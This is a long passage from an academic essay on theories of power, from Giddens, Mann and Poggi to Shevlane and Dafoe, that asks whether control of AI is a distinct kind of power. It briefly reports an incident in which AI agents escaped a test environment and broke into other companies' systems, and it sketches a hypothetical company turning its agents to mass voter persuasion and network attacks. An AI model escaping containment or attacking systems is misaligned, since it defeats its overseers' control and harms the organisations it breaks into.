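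Farrell's work suggests a different objection. According to Sahay, he sees AI as a social technology like a market or a bureaucracy, which simplifies a complex society much as a compressed image file simplifies a scene. If he is right, it may be misleading to call the AI agent a material thing that directs people, because it would belong with forms of organization from the start. The comparison does show what AI has in common with surveillance, since both turn the activities of many people into something that a manager or an official can act on. But a developer can own a model, copy it and rent it out. Nobody owns a market in that way, and a bureaucracy consists largely of officials, who are free to leave. An account of what an AI company controls therefore has to include its property.

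The AI agent therefore fits Giddens's distinction, as long as one thing can be an allocative resource in one relation and an authoritative resource in another. The developer commands the system as equipment and rents it out, while the warehouse uses it to command labour. Giddens already had to allow for this, because the tapes and discs that store modern states' records are material objects that help officials administer people.

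AI may be a bigger problem for Giddens's claim that neither resource comes first. An employer who wanted to direct a thousand people used to need foremen. Money could hire them, but choosing them, training them and keeping them loyal took much organization. If employers could rent the same ability by the hour, they could turn material wealth into command over people more directly. The concentration of authority might then depend on the concentration of hardware, roughly the reverse of what Giddens believed. This is speculative, because the warehouse still needs workers under contract, courts to enforce the contract, and managers to decide what the AI agent should aim at. But if those needs shrank, Marx's emphasis on productive forces would look more convincing than it did in 1985, though one could still describe the change using Giddens's two resources.

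### The four clusters and Mann's four sources

Giddens, too, has a list of four, the "institutional clusterings" that he argues made societies modern: heightened surveillance, capitalist enterprise, industrial production, and centralized control of the means of violence. None of them can be reduced to another. *The Nation-State and Violence*, published a year before the first volume of Mann's history, similarly complains that sociologists had written about capitalism and class for a century while almost ignoring war.

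Giddens's control of violence corresponds fairly well to Mann's military power. Surveillance overlaps with political power, though it also occurs in factories and hospitals, where Mann would see no political power. Giddens gives ideology, one of Mann's sources, no cluster of its own and deals with it through symbolic orders in his table of institutions. They differ most on the economy, which Mann treats as one source of power and Giddens divides between capitalism and industrialism.

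Giddens distinguished capitalism from industrialism in response to a dispute over which had made the modern world. Marxists said capitalism had. Their opponents said industry had, and that capitalism and socialism were minor variations on industrial society. Giddens thought this opposition was largely mistaken. Industry grew up under the stimulus of capitalism, but the two differ in their nature and effects. The Soviet Union, for example, had heavy industry without capitalists. An account of Giddens's clusters, reposted on the Chinese website 公法评论, attributes mechanized production, industrialized warfare, and changes in transport, communications and home life to industrialism.

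Technology is therefore more visible in Giddens's list than in Mann's, where machines matter mainly because they strengthen one of the four sources. Giddens's list might satisfy part of Schroeder's demand for a separate category of science and technology. An analyst could put the spread of AI into office work under industrialism, as a further stage of mechanization, and then ask which of its effects would be the same if a state owned the models. Typists and translators might lose their work under either kind of owner, but only a private owner would need to charge enough to satisfy investors.

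The clusters add less to a typology of power than they seem to, because they describe what is distinctive about modern institutions, and a cluster need not be a separate kind of power. The encyclopedia entry *Giddens, Anthony* suggests that we could relate the four, "at least schematically", to his rules and two kinds of resource. If we do, capitalism and industrialism both rest mainly on allocative resources. A manager who owns a steelworks and a commissar who runs one for the state both command material facilities, and property law distinguishes them. Industrialism describes how steel is made but not who gives the orders in the steelworks. Classifying AI under industrialism would likewise leave open who controls it.

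AI also extends beyond that cluster, since police can use it for surveillance and armies can use it in weapons. Giddens has given a reason not to add a fifth cluster for digital technology. In *Sociology and the Digital Revolution* (2015), a text on the London School of Economics website, he described the digital revolution as a growing integration of the internet, supercomputers and robotics, with supercomputers in the leading role. He called it a fundamental mistake to assign this development to "a separate space of 'tech'", because its effects on people's lives were so profound. He was discussing how sociologists should study the digital revolution and did not mention his clusters, but adding one for technology would be an example of that mistake.

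### What Giddens has said about AI

Of the four theorists, Giddens is the one who has had an official part in debates about AI, as a Labour peer on the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee from June 2017 to March 2018 (UK Parliament, *Parliamentary career*). When the Lords debated the committee's report in November 2018, he agreed with its conclusion that deep learning was not progress towards general AI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He added that there were probably "good logical reasons" why general AI would never arrive (*Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). He expected deep learning to change people's lives by spreading into every area of social and economic life, and gave the example of algorithms that already traded in financial markets without direct human intervention.

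He did not tell the Lords what the logical reasons were. The systems that now write most of Anthropic's code were developed using deep learning, so his agreement with the committee is harder to defend than it was in 2018. His forecast about the spread of the technology has proved much more accurate.

His views on control of AI were blunter. In the same speech he said that the large digital corporations "must be brought to heel" and that citizens should regain more control over their personal data. In *A Magna Carta for the digital age*, he called big technology companies the new kings and asked for a charter to govern them, as the barons' charter had restrained King John in 1215. A king commands subjects, so he may have seen these companies as holding authoritative resources as well as valuable property, but one metaphor in a newspaper-style essay is weak evidence. Neither of his speeches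 on AI applies the distinction between allocative and authoritative resources, so the classification above remains an inference.

In July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Giddens told the Lords that he had never seen anything like it in several years of studying AI. In that debate, recorded in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he partly disagreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had called generative AI an existential threat. Giddens found it awesome that machines might replicate human consciousness or even improve on it, but argued that the whole structure of science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. This is close to his view in the 1980s that resources do nothing until people draw on them in settled practices. His argument is stronger against the idea that a machine could take over science on its own than against the idea that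 a few people with machines could take over most of it.

He also said in 2023 that digital start-ups, more than the huge digital corporations, were driving much of the new wave. That fairly described how OpenAI and Anthropic began. Since then, the cost of data centres has made developers heavily dependent on companies that can spend tens of billions of dollars in a quarter, and the corporations he wanted to bring under control own much of the equipment.

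Giddens has linked AI to war more than once. In 2018 he asked ministers about autonomous weapons and warned against technology in which "human beings are simply designed out". He illustrated this with a joke about an airline cockpit shared by a pilot and a dog, in which the pilot's only job is to feed the dog and the dog's job is to bite him if he reaches for the controls. In 2023 he traced AI's origins to research programmes that the US government set up in response to the Soviet space programme, and predicted that geopolitical tension would disrupt attempts at global regulation.

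## What a kind of power needs to count as separate

Mann and Giddens both list armed force separately from the other things that states control. Runciman, who claims there are exactly three kinds of power, puts soldiers and police together under coercion. All three knew military history well, so they disagree mostly about classification. Anyone who wants to add AI control to a list of kinds of power, or keep it off, needs to decide how different two kinds must be to be listed separately.

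The closest precedent is the debate over whether military power is a separate kind of power. Schroeder points out that most social theorists recognized only economic, ideological and political power before Mann treated military power as a fourth source. In *An Anatomy of Power* (2006), a volume of essays on Mann, the Italian sociologist Gianfranco Poggi defended the older list of three, and Mann answered his critics in the last chapter.

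### Poggi's three kinds of power

Poggi sorts power by what the powerful control. According to Titunik's (2002) review of his book *Forms of Power*, Poggi treats political power as one of several forms of social power and distinguishes it by its control of the means of violence. Economic power and ideological power, which he also calls normative, rest on control of other resources.

The case against counting military power as a fourth kind starts from the fact that armies hold most of the means of violence. If control of those means makes power political, then whoever commands an army has political power, and "military power" is a name for part of it. A ruler who sends a tax collector uses force less openly than one who sends cavalry, but the villagers know that the cavalry may follow.

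Poggi allows that soldiers may disobey. According to the review site Wordtrade, the last chapter of his book examines the relationship between a state's political class and its military elite, which tends to use organized coercion for its own ends. He could accept that generals often overthrow governments and still count only three kinds of power, because a general and a president who fight over the state's weapons are fighting over a single resource.

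Some of Mann's findings support Poggi. According to Schroeder, Mann holds that states had mainly military and geopolitical functions through the French Revolution. He also finds that the money and men Western societies devoted to war peaked at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, when the state was at its largest relative to the rest of society. If military and political power grew together for centuries inside the same organization, a historian of that period would lose little by treating them as one kind of power.

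### Mann's separate networks

In *The sources of social power revisited* (2006), his reply to critics, Mann writes that his sources of power exist in real networks of people, and he contrasts this approach with that of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied power resources held by individuals. Because Mann does not sort power by resources, shared control of weapons does not decide whether two kinds of power are separate. By this standard, soldiers and officials can draw on the same weapons and still belong to different networks, with a different reach and different effects.

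The Finnish sociologist Risto Heiskala thinks several cases in Mann's histories justify treating military and political power as separate. Heiskala (2015), in *Michael Mannin maailmanhistoria ja vallan muodot*, cites the Roman Empire, and Western Europe and Japan after the Second World War, as cases in which political and military control were separate. Rome's legions sometimes made their own commander emperor against the wishes of the government in the capital. In post-war Western Europe, governments regulated daily life in detail while the United States protected them. Heiskala quotes Belgium's foreign minister, Mark Eyskens, who called Europe an economic giant, a political dwarf and a military worm shortly before the Gulf War of 1991.

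Poggi has a good reply to the post-war cases. Western European states and Japan had their own police forces and American troops on their soil, so violence still backed their laws. These cases show that a state can rely on another state's army, not that it can govern without any army. But Mann needs to show only that the political and military networks differed, and the Japanese civil service was clearly a different organization from the American army.

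The nineteenth century provides better evidence for Mann, because political and military power then changed in different directions. Schroeder reports that the state took on more functions while its size relative to society fell. Diplomacy, which Mann classes as the outward-facing side of political power, also had effects of its own. Between 1815 and 1880, the shared norms of diplomats, together with British predominance and international capitalism, kept rivalry between states fairly peaceful. When generals escape civilian control, or a whole nation mobilizes for war, military power prevails over diplomacy. Poggi could call this a conflict within political power, but a historian explaining why the diplomats lost would still have to distinguish military power from diplomacy.

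Police forces are hard for Mann to classify, as a participant objected in a seminar held by the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright. The police use organized force, but they do so inside the state and mostly as part of the routine regulation that Mann calls political. If they belong to political power, then political power includes organized force, much as Poggi says. If they belong to military power, then every interior ministry exercises both military and political power.

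Mann reduced this problem when he later limited military power to lethal violence. Earlier, as Heiskala notes, he had followed the Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer and counted even forced labour as military power, including the labour that built the pyramids and Rome's roads. On the later definition, an officer who fines a driver exercises political power, while a police unit that shoots strikers exercises military power. Some forces will still be hard to place, but that is tolerable in a typology, so critics should not reject AI control as a new category just because its boundaries are blurred.

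### Organization and holders

The dispute between Poggi and Mann suggests three tests for a separate kind of power. It might need its own form of organization, holders who are not simply those who hold another kind, or effects that the other kinds cannot explain. A fourth test, which neither relies on, is whether people comply for a distinct reason.

An army easily passes the test of organization because it has ranks, drill, barracks and stricter discipline than a tax office could impose on its clerks. AI control fails the test for now, because AI developers sell a service and are organized like other software companies, with shareholders, boards, managers and salaried staff. It might pass if developers came to hold their users together by something other than contracts, as armies and churches do with their members.

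Testing whether kinds of power have different holders needs more care, because one person can hold several kinds at once. *Power and Leadership* (Bar-Yam 2018), by a physicist who studies complex systems, describes a long trend in which Mann's four kinds of power have passed to separate groups. Its example of one person holding all four is Caesar during the Roman peace. In an idealized modern democracy, a different group would hold each kind, but real countries fall short of this. Bar-Yam thinks economic leaders dominate in the United States, political leaders in China, religious leaders in Iran and military leaders in Egypt.

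Heiskala uses Rome as an example of separate political and military power, while Bar-Yam uses it to show that one man held both. Both can be right, because an emperor who held civil and military power together could still lose both if the legions followed someone else. The only test of separateness should therefore be whether different people can hold the two kinds of power.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is relevant to whether AI developers are separate from the state. Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026)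 adds that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The voluntary accord is fair evidence that these companies remain outside the state's chain of command, since a president gives his own army orders rather than signing accords with it. But it is weak evidence of how strong the companies are. A government may accept a promise because it cannot compel a company or because it prefers not to, and American governments have broken up companies as dominant in their day as these are now. The accord may also bring the companies closer to the state if the overseer turns out to have real influence.

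The same evidence would separate any large company from the state, since a supermarket chain is also outside the chain of command. To count as a new kind of power, AI control would also have to be separable from wealth, and the evidence for that is much weaker. A poor guerrilla army can defeat a rich landowner, so military power need not depend on wealth, but whoever controls a leading AI model at present either has a great deal of money or can raise it. Nvidia signed alongside the model developers although its main business is selling them chips, so the signatories look more like an industry than like holders of a distinct kind of power.

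### Effects of its own

Mann's standard for a separate source of power has changed. In 2006 he wrote that his four networks have emergent properties, which their individual members lack, and that these give each network "some causal autonomy". He added that the networks are too closely entwined to amount to "logics of development". Ten years later, however, he credited each source with a logic of development. The permissive reading of Mann, on which AI developers could become a fifth source, is considerably easier to defend by the 2006 standard, because AI control would need only some effects that money, law, arms and belief could not explain.

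One could look for such effects by comparing two companies with equal revenue, similar lobbying budgets and the same number of employees, only one of which controls a leading model. If governments made concessions only to the company with the model, they might be responding to the investment it promised or to fear of what its model could do to computer networks. Those would be cases of economic and military power. Only the part of the difference that these explanations did not cover would be evidence for a new kind of power.

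An invitation to the White House does not show that AI companies hold a separate kind of power, because governments have often summoned bankers and carmakers whose decisions could hurt a whole country, and historians explain those meetings without a separate category of banking power. No comparison of the kind described exists for AI companies, so the result of this test is open. This result is also the most likely to change, because a single more capable model could produce new effects, while the other tests depend on how companies organize themselves and who owns them.

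### Why people hand over decisions

Poggi and Mann look at power mainly from the side of those who hold it, while Bar-Yam starts with the person who yields. He defines power as the transfer of decisions about one person's actions to someone else, usually a leader, and assumes that people yield only if they expect to be better off by doing so. He sets aside cases where one person simply pushes another, because the person pushed makes no decision.

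Suppose a villager can spend the day mending her own roof or building a wall that a leader wants. She compares what she would gain and lose from each, and her values determine how much each gain or loss matters to her. In Bar-Yam's argument, the leader has four ways to get her to build the wall, and each corresponds to one of Mann's four sources of power. The AI cases are inferences.

| Why the villager builds the wall | Kind of power | A comparable AI case |
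|---|---|---|
| She expects to do better in a group that has someone in charge | Political | Citizens accept a government's decision about who may use the strongest models |
| The leader threatens to burn her house | Military | An occupying army uses AI to find people who disobey it |
| The leader pays her | Economic | A customer accepts a developer's terms to get access |
| The leader convinces her that wall-building matters more than a dry roof | Ideological | A model changes what its users care about |

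This is a better argument than Runciman's that the list is complete, because it explains why there should be no further kinds. If people choose by costs, benefits and values, a leader can influence them by adding a cost, adding a benefit or changing their values. The only other possibility is that people gain from having a leader at all. Bar-Yam notes that changing values can reinforce itself, since people's existing values affect which new ones they will accept.

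The list is complete only if the model of choice is complete, and the model barely accounts for beliefs. A leader who lies to a villager about raiders on the road changes neither the villager's values nor the real danger. Bar-Yam can include the lie because he speaks of "apparent" costs and benefits, but he would then have to class it with threats. The AI systems that out-argued human debaters in Hackenburg's experiments raise a similar question, because their many factual claims may have changed people's beliefs about a policy without changing their values.

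Bar-Yam's derivation also differs from Mann's reasons for his list. Domhoff, whom P2P Foundation quotes, says that Mann did not derive the four sources from "any psychological assumptions about the importance of different human purposes". Bar-Yam acknowledges that Mann found discussions of basic human drives unhelpful. Domhoff's point does not refute the derivation, because Bar-Yam asks why people yield to power, not what the powerful want. But Bar-Yam and Mann could still use the same four names and classify different things under them.

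Mann and Bar-Yam differ over the police. Bar-Yam puts both police forces and armies under military power because both work by threat. Under that classification, Mann's political power would lose the penalties behind its laws and be closer to the leadership of a hunting party. The result also depends on whose compliance we examine. Soldiers may obey their officers for pay or out of loyalty, while the people they occupy obey out of fear, so a single army relies on several of Bar-Yam's motives.

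Most people who comply with AI developers do so because they want access, which is an ordinary economic reason. Cutting a customer off is harder to classify. Bar-Yam concedes that a worker who must choose between a job and starvation in effect faces a threat, and that someone who controls the only water supply can coerce people with it. He keeps economic power separate because whoever offers a benefit is usually not responsible for how bad the alternatives are. A developer that closes an account is normally not responsible for the customer's alternatives either. If it had first bought up every other supplier, it would be responsible, and closing the account would be closer to making a threat, though hardly anyone would call it military power.

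People who let an AI system decide for them offer the best candidate for a new motive. A small investor might buy whatever a model recommends because she expects its choices to be better than her own. Nobody has threatened or paid her, she wants the same things as before, and she has not joined a group. Bar-Yam's abstract description of political power covers her, since handing over the decision itself benefits her, but his examples are all joint activities, such as hunting large animals and searching for missing people.

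If trust in someone's judgement is a fifth reason to comply, it is an old one that Bar-Yam's list left out. Patients have long followed doctors, and passengers have followed navigators. AI could still change who benefits from this trust. It used to be spread across thousands of doctors, who often disagreed. If their patients all turned to two or three models, the companies behind those models could influence a great many decisions, to the extent that they could steer the advice. AI control therefore fails the test of a distinct reason for compliance, even though an old reason might give a few companies more power than any doctor had.

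### Heiskala's artefactual power

In *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions*, Heiskala (2016) proposes a longer list of sources of power than Mann's, for reasons unrelated to AI. The six sources are natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political. Natural power comes from human biology and the structure of the earth, for example from river valleys that suited early irrigation. Artefactual power covers science as an institution, along with tools, technologies and all infrastructure.

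Heiskala thinks Mann had this idea in his first volume but mostly dropped it in the later ones. He credits much of the first volume's success to the way it linked technical inventions to new forms of organization. In one passage, Mann calculates that an ancient army could march at most about 30 kilometres a day, and for only three days without new supplies, so an emperor who claimed absolute power could not have exercised it over distant provinces. In another, Mann argues that a heavier plough, drawn by oxen or horses, opened the deep soils of northern Europe to farming and helped move the centre of European power away from the Mediterranean.

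Mann objected to counting science as a fifth source of power on the grounds that it gives scientists hardly any power over other people. Heiskala answers that artefacts do distribute power. Motorways and the internet greatly favour people who have cars and computers, and they marginalise those who don't. The Berlin Wall stopped East Germans from leaving, and walls on the American border with Mexico stop migrants today.

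The Berlin Wall is a weaker example than the motorway. It held people in because guards would shoot those who tried to cross. In the days after the guards began letting people through on November 9, 1989, most of the wall still stood but no longer held them in. Mann could say the wall made East Germany's political and military power more effective. The motorway leaves a village without cars worse off even if no one gives orders. But the drivers who gain are numerous and scattered, and they have no organization through which to use their advantage over anyone.

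Mann would also ask which group organizes the new kind of power, as priests and journalists organize ideological power. Heiskala replies that artefacts have consequences nobody intended, especially in combination, and so have some power independent of the people who made them. He uses the environmental crisis as an example. Industry has given humanity its greatest successes and may now threaten its survival, and he doubts that Mann's four sources alone can explain this.

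He is right that sociologists should study such effects, but it is doubtful that they are a form of power. Many people's engines warm the climate, but that alone does not mean anyone gets their way through the warming. Similarly, if millions of people who use the same few models began to write and reason alike, the effect on a society might be large even if no developer had chosen it. Although this would be a consequence of AI, we would learn little from it about who controls AI.

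Artefactual power would also make AI look less unusual. The category already contains ploughs, motorways and contraceptives, so a language model would fit in it easily, but AI would not have a category of its own. Anyone who accepted Heiskala's six sources would still need some other way to distinguish OpenAI from a company that builds roads. Heiskala offers the longer list only as an extra tool for cases where it works better than Mann's, which may include questions about the environment.

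### A new actor with old powers

Proposals to treat AI as something new often fail to distinguish between a source of power, a resource and an actor. In the nineteenth century, for example, petroleum became an important new resource, and Standard Oil, which came to dominate American refining, was a new actor. But the company's power was economic, like that of earlier monopolists, so neither petroleum nor Standard Oil added a source to Mann's list. Likewise, an AI model can be a new resource, and its developer a new actor, without there being a new kind of power.

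*The Digital Gorilla* goes further and argues that some AI systems are themselves actors. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that AI systems screen job applicants, decide who gets loans, coordinate logistics and trade on financial markets with very little human involvement. They say earlier technologies amplified the power of existing actors, as the printing press amplified speech, whereas these systems exercise power directly. They compare AI systems with states and companies, which we treat as actors because of their position and effects.

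Not all of the examples support this. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications chose the system, decided how much risk to accept and can stop using it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply in effect that nobody can fully predict what such systems do or trace the results to a single person. The same is true of a stock exchange, but the exchange does not become an actor with power over its members when a share price is unwelcome to them.

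The comparison with companies also leaves out how a company acts. A company has procedures that let certain people decide in its name, and it can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. AI systems currently have no such standing. When the White House wanted commitments about AI systems, it got signatures from the heads of companies.

The incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies is a stronger case for AI systems as actors than a refused loan is, because no one at OpenAI had told the agents to do it. Such incidents would matter a great deal if they became common, but they are failures of control. They happen when developers do not decide what their systems do, so they cannot be evidence that developers hold a new kind of power by deciding it.

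Even if Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are right about actors, they do not add a kind of power that only AI has. They divide power into five modalities: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. People, states, companies and AI systems can all exercise power through these modalities, and the paper uses them to trace how power moves among these actors. The epistemic and narrative modalities, which concern knowledge and stories, cover much of what Mann calls ideological power, and the authoritative and physical ones overlap with his political and military power.

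Whether AI is a new actor or a new kind of power affects what lawmakers should do. If some AI systems are actors, lawmakers need ways to check the systems as well as their owners. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose dividing powers among all four actors, as federal constitutions do. If AI is a new resource that existing actors control, lawmakers can do more by limiting how much of it one company controls. Treating AI as an actor when it is only a resource could help the companies, because a developer could more easily blame its system for harm that the developer could have prevented.

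## Writing, money and AI as means that serve every kind of power

The same AI model can keep a company's accounts, write to voters and look for weaknesses in a bank's network. Petroleum also has many uses, but it can't convey ideas. One could conclude that control of something so versatile is a separate kind of power, or that it merely helps people who already hold power of a familiar kind. Writing and money have been nearly as versatile for thousands of years, and Weber, Mann and Giddens all had to find a place for them in their classifications of power.

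### Writing

Giddens treats writing as a form of storage. People can store information in their memories, but written records let rulers keep far more of it and also reach people who never meet the writer. In a small culture without writing, a chief who wants to know what a distant village owes him must send someone who remembers. With a written list, an official can check the debt years later and hundreds of miles away. Giddens therefore puts stored information at the centre of authoritative resources in any society larger than a tribe.

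Giddens also thinks that collecting and storing information was very often the main way such societies generated material wealth, so writing contributes to allocative resources as well. His table of institutions has no row for writing. A sermon, a tax roll, a bill of sale and a law code would each go in a different row, although the same scribe could have written all four.

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, lists literacy among the techniques that help a state carry out its decisions across its territory, along with coinage, faster transport and a division of labour among officials. He stresses that none of these techniques belongs to the state. In Mesopotamia, scribes at temple storehouses first used picture signs to record who owned what and who owed what to the community. The signs developed into a simpler script, which stayed inside the bureaucracy and strengthened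 the Akkadian and later empires. But by about 1000 BC, when alphabets and parchment were becoming common, the main pioneers were peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Phoenicians and Greeks, and their power came to rival that of the empires.

Mann concludes that states could not keep control of their own inventions, and he thinks this holds for such techniques in every period. As an example of techniques moving from firms to states, he says the Soviet Union used surveillance and accounting methods that resembled those capitalist firms had pioneered.

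If AI spreads as literacy did, the present concentration of control will not last, but it could take a long time to end. Writing took some two thousand years to spread from temple storehouses to village traders. People who had learned an alphabet could use it for life and teach it to their children, whereas people who rent access to a model lose it when the developer closes their account. Models with published weights are closer to the alphabet, but running a large one still takes expensive hardware.

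Weber (*From Max Weber*, 1946) describes written documents as one of the defining features of a modern office. Officials manage its business through files, which they preserve with the help of clerks and scribes. Governments call the officials, their equipment and the files together a bureau, while companies call them an office.

But Weber thought the files mattered less than the habits of the people who used them. Followers of the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to end domination by destroying public documents. Weber called this naive, because officials and the people they govern are used to following the rules and would keep following them without the documents. He said that authorities restore order after a revolt or a panic by appealing to this trained obedience.

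Weber's ranking of officials' habits above their files suits writing better than it suits AI. A tax roll has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. An AI agent can read the roll, work out who is behind on payments and send the demands. The best reason to doubt that AI is only a better kind of file is that it can take over part of what Weber credited to the officials.

### Money

In Weber's account of bureaucracy, money keeps officials dependent on their employer. A ruler without enough coin may give officials a share of the harvest, or let them collect local taxes and keep part of the proceeds. They then tend to treat the tax district as their own property, and the ruler loses control of them. A secure salary with the prospect of promotion prevents this. But Weber denies that money is decisive by itself, since ancient Egypt built a large bureaucracy while mostly paying its officials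 in kind. Giddens follows him in listing a developed money economy among the conditions for having officials who live only on their salaries.

Money also paid for armies. Weber reports that private capitalists usually raised and administered the mercenary armies of the West until the turn of the eighteenth century. The regiment was a business, and its colonel was an entrepreneur. In Prussia's standing army, company commanders owned their companies' equipment, and the state took full control of the means of war only after the Peace of Tilsit in 1807. Weber also observes that donors regularly funded party organizations in England and the United States, and that breweries were among the best-known English donors.

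Money could buy administration, armed force and political influence, yet none of the four theorists made it a category. They give no common reason, but their schemes suggest it is because what a payment achieves depends on who accepts it. A colonel supplies soldiers, a clerk supplies obedience to office rules, and a printer supplies pamphlets. A category of "monetary power" would group a prince who paid a colonel with a brewer who paid a political party, and a historian would have to separate them to explain what either could do. Money also bought less from status groups, which, as Weber notes, thought haggling dishonourable, at least among equals.

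Mann's account of the state shows that something can serve every kind of power and still be a kind of power itself. He argues that states have no means of their own and use the same economic, military and ideological means as everyone else. He still counts political power as separate because the state's organization is central and territorial. "General Motors does not rule the territory around Detroit," he writes. It rules the making of cars and some of the prospects of its employees, shareholders and customers.

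Control of AI could therefore be a separate kind of power, even though AI has many uses, but only if it came with its own form of organization. Today's developers lack one. Like General Motors, they sell to customers across borders and govern no territory.

### A general-purpose technology of power

*The Machinery of Power*, an unpublished paper by Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), makes the fullest case that AI belongs with writing. Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for an invention that affects many parts of the economy, as electricity did. Shevlane and Dafoe call AI a "general-purpose power technology", meaning that it changes how people exercise power over one another in many settings. They put writing, computers, cameras, walls, doors and locks in the same class.

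Shevlane and Dafoe take their definition of power from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, and it is much the same as Mann's. They observe that using power usually takes work. Somebody has to watch whether people comply, judge what they have done or find words that will persuade them. A machine that does some of this work can let the same ruler or manager control more people, or more of what those people do. The American government took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census, but with punched-card machines it finished the more complicated 1890 census in two.

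The paper describes four ways of exercising power, though it does not claim that the list is complete.

| Way of exercising power | How it works | An older example | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | Make an action impossible or very difficult | Gatekeepers questioned travellers before letting them into a medieval city | Blocking messages because of what they mean, without relying on banned words |
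| Incentives | Reward or punish an action | A speed camera leads to a fine | Judging things that are hard to count, such as an employee's politeness |
| Instructions | Tell people what to do as the situation changes | Governments directed distant diplomats by telegraph | Following events and planning the next step |
| Persuasion | Send a message that changes what people want or believe | Kings sent messengers on horseback | Writing messages and predicting whom they will move |

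Shevlane and Dafoe then name four AI capabilities that they say help with all of these. AI can analyse many kinds of data, including speech and video, and convert one kind into another. It can identify individuals by their faces, voices or way of walking. It can evaluate behaviour by sorting it into categories or scoring it. And it can predict how a person will respond to different versions of an intervention, such as two wordings of a tax reminder.

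A shop could use one video system in all four ways. The system could keep out a known thief, dock a rude assistant's pay, send another assistant to a queue and choose which advertisement to show a customer. Shevlane and Dafoe think the public pays too much attention to identification and too little to the other three capabilities. They also argue that the central topics of AI research matter more to power than narrow ones such as lip-reading or face recognition, because work on the central topics improves all four capabilities.

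The argument about versatility has become stronger since 2021. Shevlane and Dafoe divided each intervention into collecting data, processing it and acting on the result, and they claimed a special role for AI only in the processing. Their four capabilities did not include writing text, and they discussed systems that flexibly pursue goals mainly as a future possibility. AI agents can now also carry out many interventions themselves, for example by sending a message or closing an account.

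Even so, the paper supports the view that AI is an aid to power. It places AI in a class of technology that also includes doors, so belonging to that class does not make something a source of power. Shevlane and Dafoe say that performing the tasks is rarely enough without "background resources" such as money, reputation or legal authority. For example, a speed camera may measure a car's speed perfectly, but the local authority can't fine the driver if it has no right to issue fines. They expect AI in many areas to be a "force multiplier for existing forms of authority", because states and large firms already have most of these resources.

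An aid can still change who has power. Before the telegraph, diplomats and naval captains far from home had to make many decisions themselves. The telegraph let their governments consult and correct them, and an American admiral complained that an officer in Asia had become "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". Much of the officers' discretion had passed to the capital, although they kept their ranks and the navy had gained no new kind of power.

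Shevlane and Dafoe concede that their approach leaves out systems of ideas and the advantages people get from their social position. It also covers one use of AI at a time and does not address what happens when an organization can move all its AI from one use to another.

### Ten thousand AI agents in one day

Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agents (all figures here are invented). From midnight until eight in the morning, the agents process insurance claims for clients who pay $3 per agent per hour, and the company earns $240,000. At eight, the managers give the agents new instructions and a list of voters. Until four in the afternoon, each agent holds 15 written conversations an hour about a coming referendum, for a total of 1.2 million. At four, the managers divide the agents into 200 teams of 50 and tell each team to break into a different organization's network. Even if only one team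 in a hundred succeeds, the company controls two other organizations' networks by midnight.

Suppose instead that the company employs 10,000 clerks and asks them to become soldiers, and 3,000 agree. The company can train 500 at a time in 12-week courses, so training them all takes 72 weeks, provided it also finds weapons, officers and housing. That gives the government well over a year to notice, and any of the 7,000 who refused could tell a newspaper on the first day.

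Mann would expect the second company's difficulties. He says General Motors, the Catholic Church or the American military could supervise a state they had supported, but could not do the state's job without changing their own organization. The company with clerks would likewise have to reorganize to become an army, while the company with AI agents only has to change the agents' instructions and access.

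The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older world, because a sensible merchant who wanted an army would have paid a colonel who already had a regiment instead of training his clerks. Money could become armed force in weeks or months, depending on who was for hire and how far they had to march. The clerks could also have switched to writing political letters within days. AI agents have their clearest advantage in moving from office work to attack. The attack in the example is on computers, which would count as coercion in a broad version of Runciman's sense but falls short of Mann's lethal violence.

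Besides AI agents, the company needs a list of voters, which somebody had to compile, and a channel whose owner does not block the messages. A conversation that changes a voter's mind may have little effect by polling day, since most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured wore off within months. The company may also lose its insurance clients, whose claims stopped being processed at eight.

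Ownership of the model matters most. A company that rents its AI agents may find that the model refuses to attack anyone, or that the developer closes its account the same day. A developer that runs its own model can change the safeguards, and no AI supplier can stop it, though it may still depend on someone else's data centre. Those who control advanced AI would therefore be much more able than their customers to switch it to a new use within a day.

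### Whether the speed matters

People who think the speed is only a difference of degree can point out that everything the company did that day fits an existing category. It sold a service, then spread a message, then attacked. A car factory that switches to making tanks contributes to a different kind of power, and nobody needs a special category for factories that can switch. Telegraphs and railways also let rulers do in days or hours what had always taken weeks, and the theorists described the results with the categories they had.

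The slowest part of gaining power also depends on people outside the company. Voters have to trust what they read, and victims have to believe that obeying will end the attacks. This trust and credibility are background resources in Shevlane and Dafoe's sense, and a company may need years to acquire them even if it can redeploy its AI agents quickly. If its rivals and the government have AI agents too, they may also be able to defend themselves quickly.

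Feudal estates, like the East India Company, combined several kinds of power. Mann notes that under weak feudal states the great lords' estates took on political functions, such as administering justice and raising troops, and so became "mini-states". Historians need no special category for a lord who collected rents, judged disputes and led men to war, just as they need none for the Company.

The opposing argument starts from Mann's reasons for separating the sources of power, one of which is that armies and states control territory differently. Mann argues that soldiers can enforce everyday obedience only where they are close by and well supplied, but can threaten punishment over a much larger area. These differences come from what soldiers need, such as food, roads and discipline. A church needs believers and places to gather them. AI agents need chips, electricity and instructions whether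 they are processing claims, writing to voters or breaking into networks. Mann's scheme relies on a connection between an organization's structure and the kind of power it has, and that connection would weaken if organizations came to consist mainly of AI agents.

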